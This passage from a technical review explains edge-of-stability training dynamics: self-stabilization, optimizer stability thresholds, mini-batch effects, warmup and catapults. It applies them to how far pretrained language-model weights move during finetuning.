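Why networks sharpen remains unclear. Cohen and colleagues had no explanation in 2021, and *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) still lists it as an open problem.

### How the oscillation stops itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why the oscillation does not keep growing. They show that the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes as the weights move, pushes an oscillating network towards flatter regions. A quadratic approximation misses this effect because its curvature is the same everywhere.

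Consider a valley whose walls are steeper at one end than at the other. Let z be the position along the floor, x the distance from the middle, and the loss ½S(z)x². The slope along the floor is

∂L/∂z = ½S′(z)x²

This slope depends on x², so it has the same sign on both walls. As the weights bounce from one wall to the other, their sideways movements mostly cancel, but the pushes along the valley add up. Gradient descent goes downhill, so these pushes move the weights towards smaller S, where the walls are less steep.

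In a network, let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The multiplier 1 − ηλ then becomes −(1 + ηy), and Damian and colleagues derive a pair of approximate equations:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ
yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness, which sets the strength of the push towards flatter regions. Together they produce a cycle:

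1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows exponentially. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, so the oscillation grows a thousandfold in about 73 steps.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the push towards flatter regions becomes stronger than progressive sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
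4. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle starts again.

Meanwhile, the weights keep making ordinary progress in other directions. On average, gradient descent therefore behaves much as if it were minimising the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η.

The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable at a time, and it takes progressive sharpening as given. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an argument for why training reaches the threshold that needs neither assumption. Let d be one step and r a weighted average of the curvature along it. The step changes the loss by exactly

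−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

A step lowers the loss if r is below 2/η and raises it if r is above 2/η. Over a whole run, the total fall in loss is finite because the loss cannot drop below its minimum. So if the sum of squared step lengths grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. λmax is at least as large as the curvature in any direction, so it must also get close to 2/η or exceed it at some point in the run.

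This argument applies to long runs with a constant η. In a short finetuning run, the squared step lengths may add up to so little that r can stay far below 2/η throughout, so we can't assume finetuning reaches the edge just because long training runs do.

### Smooth models of a zigzag path

Gradient flow, a smooth path that always heads straight downhill, approximates gradient descent when steps are very small. It does not depend on the step size η, so it has no stability threshold, and its sharpness keeps rising after the real network's sharpness levels off. Several recent models still follow a smooth path but include the effect of gradient descent's oscillation.

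The central flow, from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), follows the average position of the oscillating weights. It adds a push towards lower sharpness to gradient flow, adjusted at each moment so that sharpness never exceeds 2/η. It accurately predicts the path of real networks' weights over long stretches of training. It becomes less accurate as η grows, is less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error, and may not work well for networks with ReLU. It also takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks and datasets.

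Rod Flow treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. If w̄ is the midpoint and δ is half the difference between the ends, one step of gradient descent moves the midpoint by exactly

−½η[∇L(w̄ + δ) + ∇L(w̄ − δ)]

Regis and Chewi introduce the approximation when they turn these steps into a continuous path. On a quadratic loss, their rod shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η and grows when it is above, so the model produces the threshold without an explicit constraint. They compared Rod Flow with the central flow on three small networks. Rod Flow was more accurate on a convolutional network and less accurate on a fully connected network and a Transformer, but both stayed orders of magnitude closer to the real path than gradient flow did. However, they started the comparison after the turbulent onset of the edge of stability. Rod Flow still fails when the gradient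 spikes suddenly, as any smooth approximation would.

Edge Flow does better at the onset. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives the size of the oscillation its own equation:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The oscillation takes time to grow after the sharpness S crosses the stability limit, so the sharpness overshoots before settling. Real networks show this overshoot, but the central flow omits it because it enforces the limit instantly. Edge Flow tracked the loss and sharpness of four kinds of network trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10. In simulations, following the average path in finer time steps removed the loss spikes at the onset but left the self-stabilization intact. This suggests the spikes occur because gradient descent's steps are too coarse to follow a sharp turn in the path.

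The success of these models is good evidence that the oscillation pushes networks towards flatter regions. The models are still far from predicting a finetuning run, because the tests used full-batch training on small image classifiers.

### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

Other optimizers have different thresholds. We can find them by asking what curvature makes the weights flip sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Take momentum in the form mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + gₜ. If x flips sign each time, so do the gradient λx and the momentum, which means that mₜ₋₁ = −mₜ. Substituting this gives

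mₜ = λxₜ/(1 + β)

The step ηmₜ must equal 2xₜ to carry xₜ to −xₜ, so λ = 2(1 + β)/η. Momentum raises the threshold because successive gradients in the oscillating direction have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The other convention multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, which changes the threshold to 2(1 + β)/[(1 − β)η]. With β = 0.9, the two conventions give 3.8/η and 38/η, which matches the tenfold difference in how far they move the weights.

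Weight decay moves the weight a further ηγx towards zero at each step, so the gradient part of the step needs to cover only the remaining (2 − ηγ)x. This lowers the stability limit from 2/η to 2/η − γ. The change is usually tiny. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.1, it is about 0.0015%.

AdamW combines all of this with a preconditioner, so its threshold applies to preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and colleagues derive it as

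(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, this is 38/η.

| Optimizer | Sharpness measure | Threshold | With momentum 0.9 and no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | λmax | 2/η | not applicable |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | λmax | 2/η − γ | not applicable |
| Polyak momentum (first convention) | λmax | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum | λmax | 2(1 + β)/[(1 + 2β)η] | 1.36/η |
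| Adam | preconditioned sharpness | 2(1 + β₁)/[(1 − β₁)η] | 38/η |

Nesterov momentum is a variant of momentum that in effect computes the gradient one step ahead. In full-batch experiments with both kinds of momentum, sharpness rose to the predicted threshold and levelled off.

In their 2022 work on adaptive optimizers, Cohen and colleagues first ran a simplified test, called "frozen Adam", in which the preconditioner stays fixed during training. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there for every step size they tried. They then let the preconditioner change as usual and trained the same network with eight adaptive optimizers, including Adam, and the sharpness again settled at 38/η each time.

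Adam can restore stability in a way that gradient descent cannot. If an oscillation makes the gradients of some weights larger, Adam's running average of their squares grows, and Adam takes smaller steps for those weights. Preconditioned sharpness then falls even if the loss surface has not flattened. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses this feedback for Adam's discrete steps and links it to the reversal of the gradient from one step to the next. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that ordinary sharpness can keep rising while preconditioned sharpness stays at its threshold.

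Adam's step size therefore does not set a fixed upper limit on λmax. Two base models trained with Adam at the same η could have very different values of λmax, even if both were at the edge of stability.

### Mini-batches lower the limit

In mini-batch training, each batch has its own loss surface, so a direction can be steep for one batch but flat for the loss averaged over all batches.

Suppose there are only two batches. The first has a curvature of 4 along x₁ and none along x₂, and the second has the reverse. Their average has a curvature of 2 in every direction, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 1. If we instead pick one of the two batches at random for each step, with η = 0.6, then half the time x₁ stays where it is, and half the time it is multiplied by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. The average of these factors is −0.2, so the average position over many runs approaches the minimum.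 But the average of their squares is 1.48, so the expected squared distance from the minimum grows by 48% a step. The runs move away from the minimum in different directions, which cancel out in the average position. Training is stable only up to η = 0.5, the limit set by the curvature of 4 within each batch.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the corresponding quantity in real networks. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's loss along that same batch's gradient, averaged over batches:

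E[g_BᵀH_Bg_B / ‖g_B‖²]

In the example, the stability limit 2/η is 4. For networks trained with SGD, batch sharpness settles at 2/η. The sharpness of the full loss is generally smaller, so it stays below 2/η.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap by adding gradient noise to the equations for self-stabilization. Let σ² be the variance of this noise along the top eigenvector. Each step adds η²σ² to the average of x². For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² must be 2α/β, as before. The multiplier must therefore shrink x at each step by enough to cancel the noise:

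x² ≈ (1 + ηy)²x² + η²σ²

For a small gap, this gives y ≈ −ησ²/(2x²). Substituting 2α/β for x² gives

y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α)

A negative y means sharpness settles below 2/η. The noise keeps the weights oscillating even when the surface is not steep enough to make them unstable, and this oscillation keeps pushing them towards flatter regions. Since σ² is roughly inversely proportional to batch size, halving the batch doubles the gap if α and β stay the same. With the whole dataset in each batch, the noise and the gap disappear. The formula's predictions agreed well with the gaps that Liao and colleagues measured in several kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier.

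The effect of momentum on the stability limit depends on the batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 + β)/η with large batches, as in full-batch training, but near 2(1 − β)/η with small ones. With β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and 0.2/η, so the first is 19 times the second. Plain SGD would give the lower value with a step size of 10η, which is the effective step size of this form of momentum.

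Batch size matters when comparing finetuning runs at the same η, because a small-batch run can become unstable on a loss surface where a large-batch run would be stable. Andreyev and colleagues had only preliminary results for Adam with small batches, which leaves a significant gap in the evidence for language models.

### Do language models train at the edge?

The most direct measurements come from Kalra and colleagues, who trained GPT-style language models on FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web text. They used AdamW with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and three peak step sizes. Warmup lowered the preconditioned sharpness, which then stayed at the predicted threshold while η was constant and rose again as η decayed. We would expect this from a network at the edge of stability, and it happened at all three step sizes. But these models had only about 100 million weights.

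Their measurements of OLMo-2 7B provide weaker evidence. Critical sharpness rose over most of pretraining, but this does not show how close the model was to its stability limit. Sharpness could have risen because the limit rose as η decayed, or because the model was still sharpening well below the limit.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested language models of up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they built a quadratic approximation of the loss, simulated further training on it, and compared the simulation with real training.

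The simulation eventually diverged at every step size because of negative curvature. When λ is negative, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 for any positive η, so a quadratic model keeps moving away along that direction, faster and faster. Real training remained stable because the surface does not keep curving downward indefinitely. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity and observed it in every pretraining run. The divergence happens because the quadratic approximation fails, and does not mean that η is too large.

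They therefore removed the effect of negative curvature before testing the step size. In one run, the corrected simulation was as stable as real training at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual η but diverged at 1.2 times, so the model was being trained within about 20% of its stability limit. Most checkpoints across model sizes showed a similar transition close to the actual step size.

Models left the edge of stability when the step size η became small enough, for example after decay, or when the batch size fell below a certain level. That level tended to be higher in runs with a larger critical batch size, the size beyond which bigger batches bring little further speed-up.

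The results after decay can be consistent with those of Kalra and colleagues, who saw sharpness rise as η fell. Cutting η to a tenth raises the threshold tenfold, and training may end before sharpness reaches it.

The predicted threshold may also be inaccurate. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small image classifier with several full-batch optimizers and divided the observed sharpness by the predicted threshold. If the theory were exact, this ratio would be 1 at the edge of stability. For plain gradient descent, the median ratio rose from 0.90 at the smallest step size to 1.62 at the largest. For AdaGrad, an older adaptive optimizer, it reached 21.

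These offsets arise because the usual threshold applies to steps taken entirely along the steepest direction, while the optimizer's steps point partly along flatter ones. Lee and Lee corrected for this by comparing how much the curvature along the actual step raises the loss with how much the slope lowers it. The ratio was close to 1 for most of the optimizers, including 0.98 for gradient descent and 1.00 for AdaGrad. At a ratio of 1, a step leaves the loss unchanged, which is also how we defined the critical step size. Kalra and colleagues saw a related pattern in their small image classifier, where λmax tended to oscillate above 2/η while critical sharpness stayed closer to 2/η.

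The offsets are less worrying for language models than the extreme cases suggest. The median ratio was 0.96 for Adam and 0.97 for AdamW, the optimizers that matter most here, so the usual threshold was nearly right for them. However, Lee and Lee did not test language models or small batches, and their gradient descent results show that the offset can depend on η.

Language-model pretraining therefore seems to run near the edge of stability when η is high and batches are large, though the evidence is strongest for models with under a billion weights. Once η has decayed, a base checkpoint may well be below the threshold for its final step size, but finetuning usually starts with a new step size. If η rises from 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the end of pretraining to 3 × 10⁻⁴ in finetuning, Adam's threshold falls from about 1.27 million to 127,000. A checkpoint that was stable at the end of pretraining can then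 be unstable at the start of finetuning, even though its weights have not changed.

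## The first steps of training and of finetuning

A checkpoint that is too sharp for its finetuning step size is much like a new network whose first steps are too large. Researchers have studied this problem far more closely in new networks, so that work is the best guide to what happens when training starts beyond the stability limit. A pretrained model differs from a new network in several ways, though, and instability can also damage what it learned in pretraining.

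### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that the first steps of training a wide network depend on the step size η and the initial curvature λ₀. When η is below 2/λ₀, the curvature hardly changes and the network stays in the lazy regime, where its features barely change. When η is above 2/λ₀, the loss rises sharply for a few steps while the curvature falls, and training then settles in a flatter region. They called this the catapult. If η is larger still, training diverges.

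They explain the catapult with a two-layer linear network that has n hidden units, one training input of 1 and a target of 0. Its output is f = uᵀv/√n, where u and v are the weights of the two layers. The loss is ½f², and the curvature is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. Gradient descent changes f and λ by exactly

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n)fₜ
λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − (4 − ηλₜ)ηfₜ²/n

While f is small, λ barely changes, and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, f grows in magnitude until f² is no longer negligible compared with n. The second equation then makes λ decrease, as long as ηλ is below 4.

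For example, with n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and η = 1.2, the stability limit is 1.67. The loss climbs from 0.5 to 36 in eight steps. By then the curvature has fallen to about 1.67, and the output starts to shrink. The curvature settles near 1.22, and by step 13 the loss is below its starting value. If ηλ₀ were above 4, the same term would raise the curvature and training would diverge.

In experiments with ReLU networks, the upper limit on the step size was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀, and the burst lasted fewer than 10 steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues also linearised one network after its tenth step, which froze its features. For step sizes up to about 4/λ₀, the frozen copy reached the same accuracy as the real network, so almost all of the useful change in features seems to have happened during the burst. If finetuning can set off a catapult, a few steps could account for much of the feature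 drift.

The figure of 12/λ₀ doesn't directly apply to a language model trained with cross-entropy and Adam, because these experiments used squared error and plain SGD. They also measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a step on one example changes the outputs on others. In wide networks, this eigenvalue is close to λmax.

### Step sizes far above 2/λmax

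Some networks tolerate much larger steps without any catapult. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for ten steps at many step sizes:

| Network | Loss first rises at | Sharpness first rises at | Training diverges above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 512 channels | 2.82/λ₀ | 5.65/λ₀ | 17.14/λ₀ |
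| 10 layers, 128 channels | 36.75/λ₀ | 39.39/λ₀ | 48.50/λ₀ |

In the deeper, narrower network, a step size eighteen times the usual limit of 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at initialization, never pushed the loss above its starting value. One reason is that sharpness in such networks falls by itself during the first steps, so a limit computed at initialization soon becomes outdated. Another is that the gradient may point mostly along flatter directions. Very wide networks follow the theory more closely, and their loss first rises at step sizes near 2/λ₀.

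Kalra and Barkeshli also measured the loss along the straight line between the initial weights and the weights after the tenth step. In the shallower network, step sizes between 2.82/λ₀ and 5.65/λ₀ made the loss spike during training, but the loss along that line never rose above its starting value. A barrier appeared only at step sizes from 5.65/λ₀ upward, where sharpness also began to spike. A loss spike early in finetuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has crossed into a separate valley.

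### The break-even point

Other networks start in a flat region and sharpen until they reach the limit. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, call the first moment at which SGD loses stability along the steepest direction the break-even point. Let s be the standard deviation of the curvature in that direction across training examples, and B the batch size. When the training set is much larger than a batch, SGD is stable as long as

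(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B ≤ 1

With very large batches the second term vanishes, leaving the familiar 2/η. Solving for η gives a largest stable step size of 2λ/(λ² + s²/B). If s is ten times λ, a batch of 100 lowers this limit to 1/λ, half the 2/λ allowed with very large batches.

Training with a larger step size η reaches the break-even point at a lower sharpness, so Jastrzębski and colleagues predicted that it would also keep sharpness lower for the rest of training. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the highest sharpness was 26.27 with η = 0.1 and 211.17 with η = 0.01, close to the 2/η values of 20 and 200. Sharpness peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy.

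However, the early step size does not set sharpness permanently. Cohen and colleagues showed that sharpness starts rising again as soon as η falls. A base checkpoint may therefore show little effect of the large steps early in pretraining if η later decayed for long enough.

### Warmup as curvature control

Warmup keeps steps small until sharpness has fallen far enough for larger ones. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) found that how sharpness falls depends on where the network starts.

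If the network starts sharp, its sharpness tends to fall without any instability. A slow warmup can keep η below the stability limit, which rises as sharpness falls. With a faster warmup, η exceeds the limit and triggers one or more separate catapults, each of which lowers sharpness abruptly.

If the network starts flat, its sharpness rises during warmup while the growing step size η lowers the stability limit, 2/η. Once sharpness reaches this limit, repeated catapults keep it nearby for the rest of the warmup. A longer warmup makes these catapults smaller because the limit falls more slowly.

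In both cases, warmup helped mainly by letting the network tolerate a larger peak step size. Lengthening the warmup at a fixed peak helped only slightly.

Adam's preconditioned sharpness typically starts high, even with large batches. This counts against the rival explanation that warmup helps because Adam's early estimates of gradient size come from too few examples to be reliable. Instability can also do lasting damage under Adam, because the resulting large gradients stay in the running averages. In the worst cases, the loss hardly improves on its initial value. Kalra and Barkeshli changed the initial value of Adam's squared-gradient average, which lowered the preconditioned sharpness at the start and gave benefits similar to those of warmup.

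In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) relate curvature early in training to the loss by assuming that curvature is at most a + b(L − L*), where L* is the lowest achievable loss and a and b are constants. If a and b are both 10, reducing L − L* from 9 to 1 lowers the bound from 100 to 20, so the safe step size grows fivefold. A schedule based on this rule has only one parameter to tune and matched carefully tuned linear warmup in language and vision experiments.

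This suggests that warmup may be less important in finetuning. A pretrained model usually starts with a much lower loss than a random one, even on new data, so the bound on its curvature is closer to a. But a itself could be large after a long pretraining run, and Alimisis and colleagues fitted their condition to training from scratch.

### Early sharpness in language models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues of language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Sharpness was extremely low at initialization, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. They saw the same early fall in models of up to 530 million weights and with other optimizers. Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness in the much larger OLMo-2 7B also dropped rapidly at first, then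 rose through the rest of pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues then cut the warmup to 16 steps. At every peak step size they tried, the loss stopped falling for a while near the end of the warmup, and larger peak step sizes produced higher spikes in the loss. The same thing happened with Muon, a more stable optimizer, so Adam's unreliable early averages can't be the whole explanation.

The sharpness measurements came from these short-warmup runs, so the instability itself may have caused some of the fall in sharpness, as in a catapult. Tracking sharpness in a run with very small steps would show how much it falls without instability. The measurements also used the ordinary Hessian, whereas Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned one.

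Their most useful result for practice is that the warmup length with the lowest validation loss grew in proportion to the peak learning rate, for peaks between 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004). The best warmup was 1,024 steps at 2⁻⁸. It was still 1,024 steps at 2⁻⁷, so the proportionality did not hold at that higher peak.

If the length of a linear warmup is proportional to the peak η, then η rises by the same amount at each step whatever the peak, here about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The rule therefore limits how fast η rises, which makes sense if sharpness takes a certain number of steps to fall.

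At this rate, a finetuning run would reach a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in only 26 steps. There is little reason to think a pretrained model should warm up at the same speed, because the right speed depends on how quickly sharpness can fall from its starting point, and that point is very different for a base checkpoint than for a random network.

### Starting from a pretrained checkpoint

Suppose a model finishes pretraining at a step size of η = 3 × 10⁻⁵, with its preconditioned sharpness at Adam's limit of about 1.27 million. At a finetuning step size of 10⁻⁴, the limit is only 380,000, so the model would start finetuning with a sharpness 3.3 times the limit.

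To see how unstable this is, consider a quadratic surface and hold the preconditioner fixed. Let x be the displacement from the minimum along the unstable direction and λ the preconditioned sharpness. Eliminating the momentum from Adam's update gives

xₜ₊₁ = [1 + β₁ − (1 − β₁)ηλ]xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁

Here β₁ is 0.9 and ηλ is about 127, so xₜ₊₁ ≈ −10.8xₜ − 0.9xₜ₋₁. The oscillation grows almost elevenfold per step and more than a thousandfold in three steps. The quadratic approximation would soon fail, and the outcome would depend on whether the curvature fell quickly enough. For plain gradient descent, a step size 3.3 times the limit is 6.7/λ₀, within the catapult range that Lewkowycz and colleagues found for ReLU networks.

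Warmup would make the start gentler. If η rises linearly from zero to 10⁻⁴ over 100 steps, it passes 3 × 10⁻⁵ at step 30. The preconditioned sharpness then has 70 steps to fall by 70%.

The example rests on several assumptions that may be wrong:

- **The checkpoint may be below its limit.** Cai and colleagues found that language models left the edge of stability once η had decayed far enough.
- **The loss is different.** The figure of 1.27 million describes the pretraining loss, and the finetuning loss could be more or less sharply curved.
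- **Adam's running averages usually start again from zero.** This changes the preconditioned sharpness before the model has moved at all.

Resetting the averages could raise or lower the preconditioned sharpness. If every weight's gradient is four times as large in finetuning as in pretraining, Adam's steps are a quarter as large relative to the gradient. The preconditioned sharpness in the example then drops to about 317,000, which is low enough for the model to be stable. Smaller batches can have this effect because their gradients are noisier. When noise dominates, cutting the batch size to a sixteenth makes typical gradients about four times as large. But small batches can also lower the stability limit, so they do not necessarily make training safer.

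A newly reset Adam bases its first preconditioner on a single batch. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually 0.01 but is 0.0001 in that batch. Adam then divides the weight's curvature by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, which makes the rescaled curvature a hundred times higher. The problem fades as the averages take in more batches. Kalra and colleagues rebuilt AdamW's averages for OLMo-2 7B and found that 100 steps were enough for the squared-gradient average to stabilise. They used β₂ = 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 steps. The common choice of 0.999 averages over about 1,000 steps, which is longer than many finetuning warmups.

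A pretrained model may also lack the early fall in sharpness that helps many newly initialized networks. If its sharpness was still rising when pretraining ended and keeps rising on the finetuning loss, warmup would have to lower it through repeated small catapults.

A catapult is also more harmful to a pretrained model than to a randomly initialized one, which has no learned abilities to lose. When instability moves the pretrained weights, it could damage the model's existing abilities, even if the finetuning loss recovers within a few steps. Large errors on unfamiliar data could also cause early damage, even without high curvature.

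Warmup might also erase differences in sharpness between base models. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) note in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that in training from scratch, warmup lowers sharpness to a level set by the peak step size, so differences at initialization become negligible. If finetuning works the same way, a sharp and a flat base model could have similar sharpness by the end of warmup. But the sharper model's sharpness would have dropped more, and its weights may have moved further in the process.

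### Evidence from trained networks

Few experiments have directly measured sharpness during the first few hundred steps of finetuning or during re-warming (raising η again after it has decayed). The available experiments each test part of the argument.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a larger step size can move a trained network out of its minimum. They trained image classifiers at a fixed step size until training stabilised, then continued on the same data at another step size. When the first step size was small and the second much larger, the network moved to a distant minimum with better test accuracy. A barrier of higher error separated this minimum from the one the same network reached with small steps. Since the data had not changed, the step size alone must have caused the move.

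The result also depended on the original step size. Networks first trained with moderately large steps, just above the range in which training converges, ended up close together whatever step size was used next, with almost no barrier between them. This fits the idea that small steps leave a network in a sharp region where it is vulnerable to larger ones. However, the vulnerable networks had used small steps from the beginning, while a language model usually takes large steps first and small ones later. The experiment also used SGD and held the length of the weight vector fixed, so it is weak evidence of how far AdamW, with its averages reset, would move a language model.

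In their one finetuning experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues finetuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using several step sizes. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance, which measures how much gradients differ between examples. Its peak was lower with larger steps, as in training from scratch. This suggests that step size can affect the shape of the loss surface around the model during finetuning. The evidence about sharpness is only indirect, because in their small image classifier this eigenvalue and sharpness rose together at first but diverged after sharpness peaked.

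*A Better Start* (Chen, Wen and colleagues) plots the path of SGD when finetuning a pretrained RoBERTa model, a successor to BERT, along one direction in weight space. Without warmup, large early steps carried the model out of the low-loss region around its pretrained weights, while warmup kept it in or near that region. The curvature explanation predicts this, but a single direction shows only a small part of the movement, and smaller early steps would keep a model closer to its starting point for a while on any loss surface.

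They also designed an adaptive warmup that raises η more slowly when the loss responds erratically. It treats each step as a vector made up of the change in η and the change in loss, and computes a score from the angle θ between successive vectors:

s = ½(1 − cos θ)

In finetuning, η changes by perhaps a millionth per step while the loss changes by far more, so these vectors point almost straight up or down. The score is close to 1 when the loss reverses direction and close to 0 when it keeps moving in the same direction. Both instability and ordinary variation between batches can make the loss reverse direction, so the score is not a measure of sharpness.

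The method improved RoBERTa's results by 3.43% on average. Combined with RAdam, an optimizer designed to make warmup unnecessary, it raised accuracy on a two-way question-answering task from 49.46%, about chance, to 91.78%. Early instability may have ruined the original run, but the method also rescales the loss and changes when each phase of the schedule ends, so slower warmup alone may not explain the improvement.

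A more direct test would be to finetune one checkpoint with and without its saved Adam averages, using several warmup lengths, and measure preconditioned sharpness on the finetuning loss at every step. If curvature causes the early movement, the weights should move furthest in the runs whose sharpness starts furthest above the stability limit, and a longer warmup should reduce the difference.

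## How far and in which direction the weights move

The displacement u is the vector from the pretrained weights to the current ones, and its length is the net distance moved. Path length is the sum of the lengths of all the steps, and it can be far larger than the net distance. A weight that bounces between 1 and −1 for a hundred steps has a path length of 200 but a net displacement of zero. Direction is a third quantity, since two displacements of the same length can point in very different directions.

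Near a minimum of the pretraining loss, forgetting is approximately ½κ‖u‖², an approximation Watts and colleagues also use. It therefore depends on the net displacement and its direction, and only indirectly on path length. A claim that larger steps or sharper base models make the weights "move further" could be true of net displacement and false of path length, or the reverse.

### Very small steps follow a single path

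After time η, gradient flow, whose velocity is always −g, has moved the weights to

θ − ηg + ½η²Hg + smaller terms

A gradient descent step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient. *Learning the identity* (2026) shows in a short derivation that this differs from following gradient flow for time η by about ½η²Hg, where H is the Hessian. Covering a total time T takes T/η steps, so the differences add up over the run to a gap proportional to η. Halving η and doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the gap.

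When η is very small, runs with different step sizes follow almost the same curve at different speeds. The loss falls steadily along that curve, so two runs that stop at the same loss have almost the same weights and have forgotten almost the same amount. The differences that Rofin and colleagues found at equal training loss must therefore come from steps too large for this approximation, from mini-batch noise, or from the way the optimizer turns gradients into steps.

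The size of the finite-step effect depends on curvature, because the gap contains Hg. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that gradient descent stays closer to gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

L̃ = L + ¼η‖g‖²

The gradient of the extra term is ½ηHg, which cancels the gap to second order in η. In effect, a finite step size penalises steep slopes in proportion to η. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to mini-batches.

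Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a network of two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. With a single training example (x, y), every point on the curve ab = y/x is an exact solution. Gradient descent with small steps follows gradient flow to one point on the curve, while larger steps take a longer path to a different point, where the weights are smaller and the loss surface is flatter.

The extra term vanishes at minima that fit the data exactly, so it can change which minimum training reaches but can't push the weights out of such a minimum. The approximation behind the term also fails near the stability limit. During finetuning, the term steers training towards regions where the finetuning loss is flat, but the pretraining loss may be steep there.

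### Distance moved per unit of loss removed

A gradient step has length η‖g‖. By the second-order expansion, it lowers the loss by

η‖g‖² − ½η²gᵀHg = η‖g‖²(1 − ½ηλ)

where λ is the directional curvature along g. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the distance moved per unit of loss removed:

1 / [‖g‖(1 − ½ηλ)]

For a given gradient length, the distance moved per unit of loss removed depends on step size and curvature only through their product, ηλ, so doubling either has the same effect. Compared with an infinitely small step, this distance is 1.11 times as large at ηλ = 0.2, twice as large at ηλ = 1 and ten times as large at ηλ = 1.8. At ηλ = 2, the stability limit, the step removes no loss.

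The same reasoning works for any optimizer. If the update is −ηΔθ, the loss falls by about ηΔθᵀg(1 − η/η_c), where η_c is the critical step size. The distance moved per unit of loss reduction is therefore larger than for a very small step by a factor of 1/(1 − η/η_c), which is 2 at half the critical step size.

This supports Rofin and colleagues' idea that a sharper start acts like a larger step. They make a parallel argument that representation drift grows roughly in proportion to step size, while the loss removed by the step grows more slowly. But the formula compares runs at equal loss and holds ‖g‖ fixed. A sharper surface often has larger gradients, which reduce the distance needed to remove a given amount of loss. Summed over a run, the formula also gives only the length of the path, which doesn't determine where the weights end.

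### Two runs in a steep-sided valley

Take a valley with a curvature of 100 along x and 1 along y:

L(x, y) = 50x² + ½y²

Both runs start at (1, 1), where the loss is 50.5. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.001, x shrinks by 10% a step. With η = 0.019, just below the stability limit of 0.02, x is multiplied by −0.9, so its magnitude also shrinks by 10% a step but its sign changes each time.

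| | η = 0.001 | η = 0.019 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 22 | 20 |
| Final loss | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Net movement along the steep direction | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Net movement along the flat direction | 0.022 | 0.32 |
| Net displacement | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Path length | 0.90 | 16.7 |

The two runs reach nearly the same loss and end nearly the same distance from the start. But the second run's path is more than eighteen times as long, and it moves nearly fifteen times as far along the valley floor. Its displacement is 20 degrees from the steep direction, compared with about 1 degree for the first run.

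The large step doesn't approach the minimum any faster in the steep direction, because overshooting by 90% leaves the weight as far away as covering only 10% of the distance. In the flat direction, it doesn't overshoot, and each step moves the weights nineteen times as far as the small step would. By the time the weights have settled enough in the steep direction to bring the loss down, they have moved a long way in the flat direction.

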